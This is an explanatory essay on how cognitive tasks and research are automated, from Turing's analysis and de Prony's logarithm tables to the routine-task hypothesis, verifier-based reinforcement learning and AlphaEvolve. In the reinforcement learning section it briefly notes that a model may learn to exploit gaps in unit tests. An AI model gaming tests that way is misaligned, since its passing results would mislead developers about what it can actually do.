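# Automating cognitive tasks and automating innovation: how formalised tasks pass to machines, and what happens when research is one of them

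## Tasks, algorithms and research: the ideas needed

Automating cognitive tasks means passing mental work, such as calculating, classifying, planning or designing, from people to machines. It is older than the electronic computer, since printed tables of logarithms had already spared astronomers and navigators much long multiplication. Automating innovation is the same process applied to the research that leads to new methods and products. Both now happen in companies that build artificial intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

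The subject rests on two claims. The first is that a machine can take over a cognitive task once somebody has put the task in a form that a machine can execute or check. The second is that research consists at least partly of such tasks, so automating some of them can speed up later innovation. The second claim depends on the first. If nobody can find an executable or checkable form for, say, judging which of two odd results deserves a follow-up, people still have to do that part of the research, which limits how far the speed-up can go. Automating research may also improve the technology used for automation, whereas automating payroll does not improve the next payroll machine.

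### Tasks and the machines that do them

A task is a unit of work with an input and a desired output. A job or a research project is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over tasks rather than bundles. For example, the Hong Kong subway has to schedule some 2,600 engineering activities, carried out by 10,000 workers, in a typical week. According to Deloitte's *Cognitive technologies*, a guide for business readers, the operator installed software that contains its experienced planners' rules of thumb, along with constraints such as limits on noise at night. The software compares many candidate schedules and keeps the best, which saves two days of planning work a week. The planners kept their jobs and spend the saved time on problems that need negotiation.

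Automation, in the strict sense, means that a machine performs a whole task that a person used to perform. Assistance leaves the person doing the task, only faster or better. The Hong Kong software automates one task and thereby assists the people whose job contains it, so whether it counts as "automation" depends on whether one looks at the task or the job. Many authors use the word more loosely. Deloitte uses it for both augmenting and replacing workers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, applies "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research, because the contributions of people and machines are hard to separate. That usage is reasonable for describing office work, but the strict sense matters more for questions of speed, since a task that still involves a person can go no faster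 than that person.

The term "cognitive technologies" appears mostly in business writing, where it refers to products of AI research such as computer vision, speech recognition and machine learning. Deloitte defines them as technologies that perform tasks people have traditionally assumed need human intelligence. Which tasks meet that definition changes over time, since people once assumed that multiplication needed human intelligence. This subject needs a broader definition, in which a cognitive technology is any technology that performs mental tasks, from printed tables to language models.

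Before a machine can do a task, somebody has to formalise it, which means putting it in an exact form. They can write a procedure for the machine to follow, or they can write a test of success that the machine can apply and leave it to search for something that passes. A test that works without a person judging is called a *verifier*. The subway software uses both approaches, with rules taken from the planners and a way to tell a better schedule from a worse one. The test is often easier to write than the procedure, because much expert skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people can exercise but cannot fully state as rules.

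An algorithm is an exact procedure, a finite list of steps that anyone can carry out without judgement. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives four conditions: the instructions are exact and finite in number; following them without error produces the result in finitely many steps; a person could in principle carry them out with only pencil and paper; and that person needs no insight or ingenuity. Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers share a factor above 1 meets all four, and a clerk can get the right answer by following it without knowing why it works. For example, dividing 35 by 12 leaves a remainder of 11, dividing 12 by 11 leaves 1, and dividing 11 by 1 leaves 0. The last remainder before zero is 1, so 35 and 12 have no common factor above 1.

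### Turing's human computer

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote for a living, and thousands of them worked in business, government and research. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what such a person could compute. The Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, was the mathematician David Hilbert's challenge to find a method for deciding whether any given formula of a standard system of logic is provable. Turing suspected that no such method existed, and to prove it he first had to define what a method is.

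Turing breaks calculation down into simple steps. A person writes symbols on squared paper, which can be one long strip instead of a sheet. The number of different symbols is finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once and can shift their gaze only a limited distance at each step. They also have a finite number of possible "states of mind". The current state and the symbols in view determine the next step: the person changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters another state of mind. A machine with a paper tape, a scanner and one internal setting for each state of mind can reproduce every one of these steps, so it can do the person's work.

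Turing answers the objection that a state of mind is richer than a setting of levers and wheels by replacing the state of mind with a written note. He imagines that the person does at most one step at a sitting and each time leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note must contain enough for somebody to carry out one step and write the next note, so the notes and the tape determine the whole calculation.

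Turing's most important result for automation is the universal machine. A finite table of instructions (in this state, on reading this symbol, do that) fully describes any Turing machine, and the table can be written as a string of letters or a single whole number. Turing gives a 47-digit number for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. He then sets out the design of a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine on its tape, looks up the instruction that applies, carries it out, and repeats. To automate another task, one writes a new description and leaves the hardware unchanged. Nearly every modern computer follows this plan, with a memory that holds both instructions and data and a mechanism that carries out the instructions.

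So one general machine can run any procedure that people can state exactly. This is the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and Alonzo Church, who independently arrived at an equivalent definition. Logicians argue for it rather than prove it, because "what a person could do by rote" is an informal idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the evidence. Every attempt at an exact definition has picked out the same class of functions, which is impressive, but the logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that they could all share a systematic error. Turing's direct analysis of the human calculator therefore carries more weight. But it covers only work done by rote, and leaves open how much of thinking, or of research, anyone can put into that form.

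### Whether an algorithm exists, whether anyone has it, and what it costs

Discussions of what machines can do often conflate three questions: whether an algorithm for the task exists, whether anyone has it, and whether anyone can afford to run it.

Turing proved that no algorithm exists for some tasks. Suppose a machine D could examine the description of any machine and report whether it will print digits forever or get stuck. We could then use D to build another machine, H. H goes through the whole numbers in order and uses D to find those that describe machines that never get stuck. It copies the first digit of the first such machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. H never gets stuck, because D always gives an answer. But H eventually reaches the number that describes H itself. D must report that H never gets stuck, so H must then work out a particular digit of its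 own output, which it can do only by first working out that same digit. H therefore gets stuck after all. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist, and Turing derives from it that the decision method Hilbert sought cannot exist either.

In the seventeenth century Leibniz imagined an *ars inveniendi*, a mechanical art of discovery that would in time settle any scientific statement as true or false. The results of 1936 limit the automation of research by ruling out a universal method of that kind, even for mathematics alone, but they still allow machines that find proofs. Turing himself describes a machine that lists all the provable formulas of Hilbert's system one after another, so anything provable will eventually appear on its list. But no machine can recognise, in every case, that a formula will never appear.

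Whether anyone has an algorithm for a task depends on what research has been done, even if the task itself never changes. There has long been a slow way to test whether a number is prime, which is to try every smaller divisor. Researchers did not find a general method with a guarantee that the work grows only moderately with the length of the number until 2004, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts.

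An exact procedure can still take too long to carry out. Euclid's method needs at most about five divisions for each decimal digit of the smaller number, so a clerk who can write the numbers down can also finish the job. Finding a number's factors by trying every smaller divisor is just as exact, but it can take far longer. For a number with 60 binary digits, the search could take longer than the age of the universe at one division a second, and each further binary digit doubles the work. Computer scientists therefore call a problem feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and they have traditionally treated problems with exponential growth as intractable. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that such difficulty is a property of the function itself, just as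 uncomputability is.

A machine may be able to find a useful answer even when the exact answer would take too much computation. Every known method for deciding who wins at chess on a board of any size has to search a number of cases that grows at least exponentially with the size of the board, yet chess programs beat every human player without solving the game. Better algorithms can also reduce the computation a task needs, as happened with prime numbers, and finding them is one of the research tasks that people now hope to automate.

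### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, piece by piece. Developers make one in two main stages. In *pretraining* they run it over enormous amounts of text, and after each batch of predictions they adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. The online guide *Understanding AI* compares this to one big loop in a program, repeated many times. In *reinforcement learning* the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They call a set of tasks with its scoring an environment. An employee of a leading AI company, who took part in the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more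 than he could have built alone.

A trained model is still an algorithm in Turing's sense, because running it is arithmetic on a fixed list of numbers. But nobody wrote down the steps for summarising a contract or repairing a program. The model can do these tasks because of numbers set during training. Its developers can run the algorithm, but for the most part they cannot work out its steps from those numbers.

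All of this uses computing power, or *compute*, of three kinds. Training compute goes into making a model. Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made* puts it at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, an estimate that predates the current generation. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test which training methods work. Inference compute goes into running a finished model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes how, for years, developers made progress mainly by using more compute to train bigger models. Using more compute to run the models has since become a second route. AISI researchers found in 2026 that raising the cap on the compute an agent may use in a test changes both its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A claim that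 a model can do a task is therefore incomplete unless it states how much compute the model may use. The three uses also compete for the same chips.

### Research as a bundle of tasks

An innovation is a new method, product or idea that people put to use, and much of the work of producing one is research. Toner and colleagues divide AI research between the two main roles at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, make things run faster and collect data. The division is rough, and the authors acknowledge that nobody yet has a detailed and widely accepted account of what AI research involves.

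How much of the bundle a machine can take over depends on what is in it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. If so, AI research is unusually well suited to automation, because software is already half formalised, in that a program runs or crashes, and passes its tests or fails them. This description fits the engineers' list much better than the scientists' list, and it also fits the record so far. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading developers report that AI generates most of their new code, while no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

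When AI does some of the research that produces better AI, the process is a feedback loop, because its output becomes one of its inputs. Many authors call this recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for the case where no person is involved.

### Growth rates and elasticities

A quantity grows *exponentially* when it rises by the same percentage in every period. An output of 100 that rises by 10 per cent a year reaches 110, then 121, and after twenty years about 673, whereas a flat increase of 10 a year would bring it to 300. The yearly increases keep getting bigger, but the doubling time stays at a little over seven years. People who expect AI research to "accelerate" often mean that the percentage itself will rise, so that the doubling time shrinks.

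An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If a laboratory hires one per cent more researchers, buys no more computers, and gets 0.4 per cent more results, the elasticity of results with respect to staff is 0.4. If the elasticity stays at 0.4 over larger changes, doubling the staff multiplies results by $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32. AI systems that did the work of a second staff of the same size, on the same computers, would also increase results by about 32 per cent.

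## Automating a task by writing down its rules

The oldest way to automate a mental task is to break it into steps so exact that they require no judgement, then build a machine to carry them out. Turing's 1936 analysis showed how far this can go in principle. By then, people had been organising calculation into such steps for more than a century, and the most famous early attempt used no machines.

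### De Prony's logarithm factory

In the 1790s French reformers introduced the metric system and divided the right angle decimally instead of into 90 degrees. This made the existing trigonometric tables useless to anyone who adopted the new units. Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who directed the national land survey, had to compute new ones, along with the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, to at least 14 decimal places. He recalled in an 1824 speech, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, that he could not hope to live long enough to finish by the usual methods. Then he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* at the passage on the pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

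De Prony divided his staff into three groups. A few mathematicians of high standing chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and wrote the top line of each sheet. The third group filled in the other 99 lines by adding and subtracting in a fixed order. Its members needed to know only those two operations and to write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day. The office did everything twice as a check. By his count, the finished tables held about 2.3 million numbers. At most 1 per cent came directly from the formulas, and the rest came from the third group's sums. He noticed that the workers with the least education or intelligence, who lived by routine, handed in the sheets with the fewest errors.

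De Prony put the third group at seventy or eighty people, and at other times claimed up to 200. The historian Denis Roegel (2011) checked the salary lists for *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 at once. They worked from 1793 to about the middle of 1796 and filled seventeen large volumes, which were never printed, largely because the collapse of France's paper money ruined the contract with the printer. Still, people who could only add and subtract were producing logarithms to 14 places, which none of them could have worked out from a formula.

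### Replacing multiplication with addition

What made this possible was the *method of finite differences*. Suppose we want a table of $x^2 + x + 41$. Computing each entry directly means squaring a number every time. Instead, we can work out the first few entries, subtract each from the next to get the first differences, and then subtract each of those from the next to get the second differences:

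| $x$ | $x^2 + x + 41$ | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |

If $f(x)$ is the formula, the first difference is $f(x+1) - f(x) = 2x + 2$. This goes up by 2 whenever $x$ goes up by 1, so the second difference is always 2. A worker who receives only the top line (41, 2, 2) can therefore continue the table for ever. For each new line, the worker adds the first difference to the value, then adds 2 to the first difference. At 53 the first difference is 8, so the next value is 53 + 8 = 61. The first difference then becomes 10, and the next value is 61 + 10 = 71. The worker never multiplies and need not know that the table has a formula.

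The top line really does contain the whole table. Isaac Newton's formula gives the entry $p$ lines further down as

$$u_p = u_0 + p\,\Delta u_0 + \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\,\Delta^2 u_0 + \dots$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value, $\Delta u_0$ its first difference and $\Delta^2 u_0$ its second. Putting in 41, 2 and 2 gives $41 + 2p + p(p-1)$, which is $p^2 + p + 41$ again.

The same method works for any polynomial, with more columns for higher powers. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so none of its columns of differences becomes exactly constant. But over a short stretch, the higher differences become too small to affect the digits that matter. As Roegel describes, the skilled calculators therefore supplied a new starting line for every 200 numbers, with six columns of differences, and the third group calculated the values in between.

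Choosing those starting lines took expertise, because small errors in them grow. By the 200th line, an error of one unit in the first difference becomes an error of 200 units, and the same error in the third difference becomes one of 1,313,400. Somebody had to work out in advance how many extra digits each column needed. Roegel finds that the scheme still left a good deal unspecified, and that the tables would have been more accurate if the office had taken more care over some of its starting values. Even for addition and subtraction, instructions that look complete can turn out to have gaps when many people have to follow them for three years.

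### Babbage's engine, and who was left

The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do the third group's work. In 1822 he described a small working model to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society. It could make any table whose second differences are constant, and he used it to tabulate $x^2 + x + 41$. In one trial it produced thirty entries, containing 82 digits, in two and a half minutes. A friend copying down the results could stay ahead of the machine until the numbers reached four digits.

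The method also made the results easy to check. Each value in such a table builds on the one before, so a mistake in one line carries through to those below it. Babbage proposed to compute the last entry on each page separately, in advance, and compare it with the engine's. If the two agreed, he reasoned, the page was right, and if not, the engine could run it again.

Babbage estimated that an engine of this kind would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12. Only one or two mathematicians would be needed, because the formulas were now in print, and the third group would disappear. The middle group would stay, handing its numbers to the engine instead of to people. Babbage's total is too high if Roegel is right about the salary lists, but the savings would still come almost entirely from the third group, whose work required no judgement. In his later book, *On the economy of machinery and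 manufactures*, Babbage wrote that the economic reason for dividing mental labour like this is that an employer can then buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. The division also leaves some steps needing so little skill that a machine can do them.

Lorraine Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to the bottom group and too little to the middle one. The seven or eight calculators in the middle group turned difficult mathematics into thousands of additions, so they wrote the algorithms. The machine was easier to imagine but took much longer to come into use. Babbage never completed his engines. The Arithmometer, a reliable calculating machine, dates from 1820 but was not widely used until the 1870s. Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, began to rely on machines only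 around 1930.

When the machines did arrive, they made more work for the people who planned the calculations. The *Almanac*'s superintendent used to assign the Moon's transits to one experienced man, who returned copy ready for the printer four or five months later. With machines, according to Daston, the superintendent had to split the same job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions for them. Preparing the work took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper, because the operators (young unmarried women, under the civil service rules of the time) earned much less. So writing down the rules has a cost, which an organisation recovers only on work it repeats many times.

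### The routine-task hypothesis

Electronic computers made this route to automation cheap enough to change whole economies. The best-known account of how they changed work comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They were trying to explain why American firms that adopted computers also wanted more university graduates. They proposed that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, which machines can do by following explicit rules, and complement people in the rest, such as solving new problems, persuading and managing. Computers complement people by making their work more valuable. For example, a lawyer who can search every past case in seconds gives better advice.

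Autor and colleagues put this into a simple equation for output:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $L_R$, $L_N$ and $C$ are the amounts of routine labour, nonroutine labour and computing, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. Computing is added to routine labour and can replace it entirely, but it cannot replace nonroutine labour, which multiplies the rest. If $\beta$ is one half, quadrupling the total routine input doubles both output and what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds. As computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work falls with their price, and workers who can switch move to nonroutine work.

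To test this, they measured what people did at work using the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations for the skills and aptitudes they require. They matched the ratings to census and survey records of workers from 1960 to 1998, then ranked jobs on each kind of task, on a scale where the average job in 1960 stood at 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and for routine manual tasks by 4.3, while the average for nonroutine analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points and for nonroutine interactive tasks, such as managing people, by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common.

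Both the timing and the location of the shift from routine to nonroutine work fit the hypothesis. Autor and colleagues found that the industries that took up computers fastest also shifted furthest, and they found no such link in the 1960s. An industry's share of routine tasks in 1960 also predicted its computer use by 1997. Of two industries ten percentage points apart in that share, the more routine one ranked on average 19 places higher in computer use, on a scale of 100. The prediction is loose, since the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries. But computers adopted after 1960 cannot have caused differences that already existed in 1960.

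Tasks also changed within occupations. The government's 1976 careers handbook describes secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers, while the 2000 edition describes many secretaries as training new staff and doing research online. Occupations that computerised faster between 1977 and 1991 lost more routine cognitive work, but there was no such pattern for routine manual work.

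How much of the rising demand for graduates this explains depends on what one counts. The abstract gives 60 per cent for 1970 to 1998. In the body of the paper, the shifts that Autor and colleagues attribute to computers explain 20 to 25 per cent over that period if one counts only the movement of workers between occupations, and 60 to 90 per cent for 1980 to 1998 if one also counts changes inside occupations. They call this last exercise illustrative, because firms decide on computers and on job content together, and one does not simply cause the other. The measures are also rough. "Finger dexterity", for instance, stands in for all routine manual work, and with a broader set of ratings the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work is statistically significant only for the 1990s. I trust the direction of these results much more than any single percentage.

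### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to explain why nonroutine tasks had resisted automation. Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can drive a car well without being able to explain how, and engineering theory cannot teach someone to drive. Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine because people can do both without being able to state the rules they follow.

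Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, turned the observation into a general argument about the limits of automation. A computer only follows its program, and a programmer can't write that program without fully understanding the steps of the task. Programmers can do this for payroll or putting names in alphabetical order, where the computer goes through much the same steps as a clerk once did. But people understand many tasks only tacitly and can't write down the steps, so those tasks stay with people. Autor's examples are organising a closet and developing a hypothesis. If he is right about the second, part of research can't be automated this way, however cheap computers become.

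Autor did not think the barrier was permanent. He described machine learning as an attempt to get round it by having machines infer, from human examples, the rules that people apply without knowing them. The 2003 paper likewise limited its claims to what computers could do at the time.

### The machine can use a different rule

The economist Daniel Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, starts with forecasts that proved wrong. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving as an example of a task that computers could not readily take over, and a crude type of driverless car appeared two years later. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. A later paper by Autor gave the example of identifying a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, and an app could do that within the year. Computers can now also read handwriting, another task they were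 expected to find difficult.

One can explain these failures without giving up the hypothesis. The tasks may have been more routine than anyone realised, and better technology may have uncovered the hidden rules that people were following. This is how Autor explains machine learning. Susskind accepts that this may sometimes happen, but thinks it misses the main point. The argument from Polanyi works only if the machine must follow the same rule as the person, but a machine can use any rule that gets the task done, and the rules people actually use are a small part of these. If so, a driver's inability to explain their driving tells us very little about whether a machine can drive.

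Susskind's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By Kasparov's account, it examined 200 million possibilities a second, which no person does. Susskind also cites a system that judges from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is cancerous, as accurately as dermatologists do. Its makers drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. He even includes the early Google car. Autor himself had pointed out that it steered by comparing what its sensors detected with a detailed map prepared in advance, and had likened it to a train on invisible tracks. Susskind takes this as evidence that the car drives in a way no person does.

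Susskind therefore proposes to replace "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if somebody can write a routine that lets a machine perform it, whether or not the routine resembles what people do. The older hypothesis becomes a special case that holds where the machine has to copy the person. Susskind adds that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time and is likely to be far larger in the future than in the past.

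I think the objection succeeds against the strong form of the hypothesis, that machines cannot do nonroutine tasks. It does not refute the weaker form, that computers are better at routine tasks than at others, which is all that the evidence from 1960 to 1998 supports. Susskind's replacement term, "routinisable", also has a drawback. We can find out whether a task is routine by asking the people who do it to explain the steps, but we can only be sure that it is routinisable by automating it. Claims that use the term are therefore hard to refute and not much help in forecasting.

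### Arithmetic, chess and faces

Arithmetic looks like the easiest case for Autor, since anyone who can do long multiplication can also explain it. Both accounts predict that machines will take it over, but the machines often did not copy the human method. To find $x^2 + x + 41$ for $x = 20$, a person squares 20, whereas Babbage's engine used repeated addition. Daston notes that later calculating machines rarely worked the way schools taught, and that different machines used different algorithms. Being able to state a rule therefore helps to automate a task, but the machine's builder may still prefer a different rule.

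Autor and colleagues use two meanings of "routine" within a page of each other, and chess illustrates the difference. Under the first, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Under the second, a task is nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them down. A grandmaster can state all the rules of the game but cannot fully explain how they see that one position is better than another. Grandmaster-level chess is therefore nonroutine under the second meaning, which makes Deep Blue a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. Under the first meaning, chess was always routine, but the hypothesis is then close to the claim that machines can do whatever machines can do. Only the second meaning lets us predict which tasks can be automated, and chess refutes it as a strict limit. Deep Blue's programmers wrote down a way of searching for good moves,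 which did not require a grandmaster to explain how they find their own.

Face recognition is a harder case for both sides. Polanyi himself gave the example that we can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot say how we do it. Phones and passport gates now recognise faces too. Their programmers used machine learning, so the program's behaviour comes from numbers set during training on example photographs. Autor is right that the programmers did not ask people for their rule and type it in, but they did not write a different rule by hand either, as the chess programmers had. It is difficult to establish whether the numbers amount to the rule that people follow tacitly, as Autor's explanation would have it, or to some other rule. Susskind concedes that the rules inside such systems are opaque. The distinction hardly matters for automation, because training only needed somebody to say whose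 face was in each photograph, without explaining how they recognised it.

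## Automating a task by specifying what counts as success

The developers of face recognition formalised the goal and left a computer to search for the procedure. Such a search can make many bad guesses as long as the check catches them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rate of change. Courses often teach techniques for solving them without justification. This does little harm, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. According to the post, the same reasoning applies to AI, so an unreliable source of answers is acceptable if checking an answer takes far less work than producing one.

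### Learning from examples

Suppose developers want a program that names the person in a photograph. They collect $n$ photographs, attach the right name to each, and look for the program with the lowest average loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$x_i$ is photograph number $i$, and $y_i$ is the name that people attached to it. The program is $f$ and its adjustable weights are $\theta$, so $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the program's answer for that photograph, usually a probability for each possible name. The loss $\ell$ compares this answer with $y_i$ and gives a larger number for a worse answer. The formula averages the $n$ losses.

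A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the right name. If it gave the right names in three photographs probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 1.03. The computer then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower this average, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the three probabilities become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average loss falls to 0.61. Training repeats this step a huge number of times. The pretraining of a language model uses the same formula, with a stretch of text as $x_i$ and the piece that comes next as $y_i$, so nobody has to label the data because the right answer is already in the text.

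The formula captures only part of what the developers want. A program could reach a low loss by memorising the $n$ photographs, so developers hold back some examples and test the finished program on those. The loss is also measured against the labels, even when they are wrong. If the person labelling the photographs mixes up a pair of twins, training pushes the program towards the same mistake. Somebody must also know the right answers in advance, which is a serious limit in research, where people are still looking for them.

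### Learning from a test instead of an answer

A verifier can often check whether an answer is right even when nobody has yet written down a right answer. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses this to train a model. For example, the model might practise by writing a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once the list is in order.

The model first writes, say, eight programs, which differ because it chooses each piece of text partly at random. The training software runs every program on a set of *unit tests*, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The median of 3, 1, 2 should be 2, and the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 should be 2.5, halfway between the two middle values. Suppose six programs sort the list and return a single middle entry, which is wrong for lists of even length, while the other two handle both cases. Those two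 receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, so the average reward is 0.25.

The software then changes the model's weights. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is one of the eight programs, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The probability that the model writes that program is $p_\theta(a_i)$, and the term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each passing program enters the sum with a factor of 0.75 and each failing one with a factor of −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write programs like the two that worked. At no point did anyone show it a correct program. Models that go through this on large sets of coding and mathematics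 problems pick up general habits too, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations, though nobody programmed the habits in.

If all eight programs in the example fail, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero and the model learns nothing, so practice problems have to be ones the model can sometimes solve. If the tests contain only lists of odd length, all eight programs pass, and training does nothing to correct the six bad ones. A model may also learn to exploit such gaps in the tests, and this problem grows with more training.

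The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes two situations that people tend to confuse. A coding task may come with its own tests, so anyone can check a solution to it. In competition mathematics, trainers can check solutions to practice problems only because they already have the answers, and they hope the skill carries over to problems whose answers nobody has. If an open research problem comes with its own test, researchers can search directly for a solution that passes, whether or not the model improves at anything else.

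### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to do this kind of search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and the model uses the better programs to propose further changes. The stock of programs improves while the model's weights stay the same.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others that may provide ideas. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a Gemini model for an improvement, which the model writes as a list of edits, each replacing specific lines with new ones. The system applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores it with its score. A small, fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a larger one occasionally supplies better ones. To save computing, the evaluator can start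 with easy tests and drop the programs that fail them. The database keeps some variety because a search that builds only on the best program so far can get stuck.

An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked on a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a model and could only use tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate. Novikov and colleagues checked which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time, on one or both of two mathematical problems. Results got worse when they always gave the model the original program instead of earlier successes, when they left out background on the problem, and when they used only a small model. So the method needs good proposals as well as a test,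 and better models make better proposals.

People had to supply an evaluator and a starting program, and mark the parts of the program that could be changed. The starting program could be crude, as long as it ran. In mathematics the evaluator was often short. In a search for the largest network with some property, for instance, it runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns the network's size. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took a matter of hours to set up. But mathematicians, including Terence Tao, had suggested many of the problems and advised on how to state them. Other users found the setup much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the system, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not known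 they needed to state, and scores that would lead the search to valid solutions. Writing a test can therefore require long preparation, as writing instructions did at the *Nautical Almanac*.

#### Scheduling, training and chips

The scheduling result is simple enough to follow in full. Google's data centres have to assign each incoming job to a machine with enough free processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, the idle half goes to waste. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule that ranks the available machines, and tested candidates in a simulator built on past workloads. The winning rule was

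$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the same fraction for memory. A machine on which the job takes half of each scores −3. One on which it takes a tenth of the free processors and nine tenths of the free memory scores about −10, so the job goes to the first machine, where it uses up both resources evenly. The rule did better than the existing one on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, and Google put it into use everywhere. It recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The team preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read it.

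To speed up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chip. The score was the running time measured on real chips. Novikov and colleagues collected typical matrix sizes from users, gave half to the search and kept half for testing. The new rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the operation takes up only about a twentieth of training time, so even a much bigger speed-up would have saved little more. The work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Novikov and colleagues call the gains from this kind of self-improvement moderate and say they take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

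The chip result was weaker. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chip, the TPU, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been no different. In Google DeepMind's follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design from the system as counterintuitive but so efficient that it went into the next generation of TPUs.

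#### Mathematics and later uses

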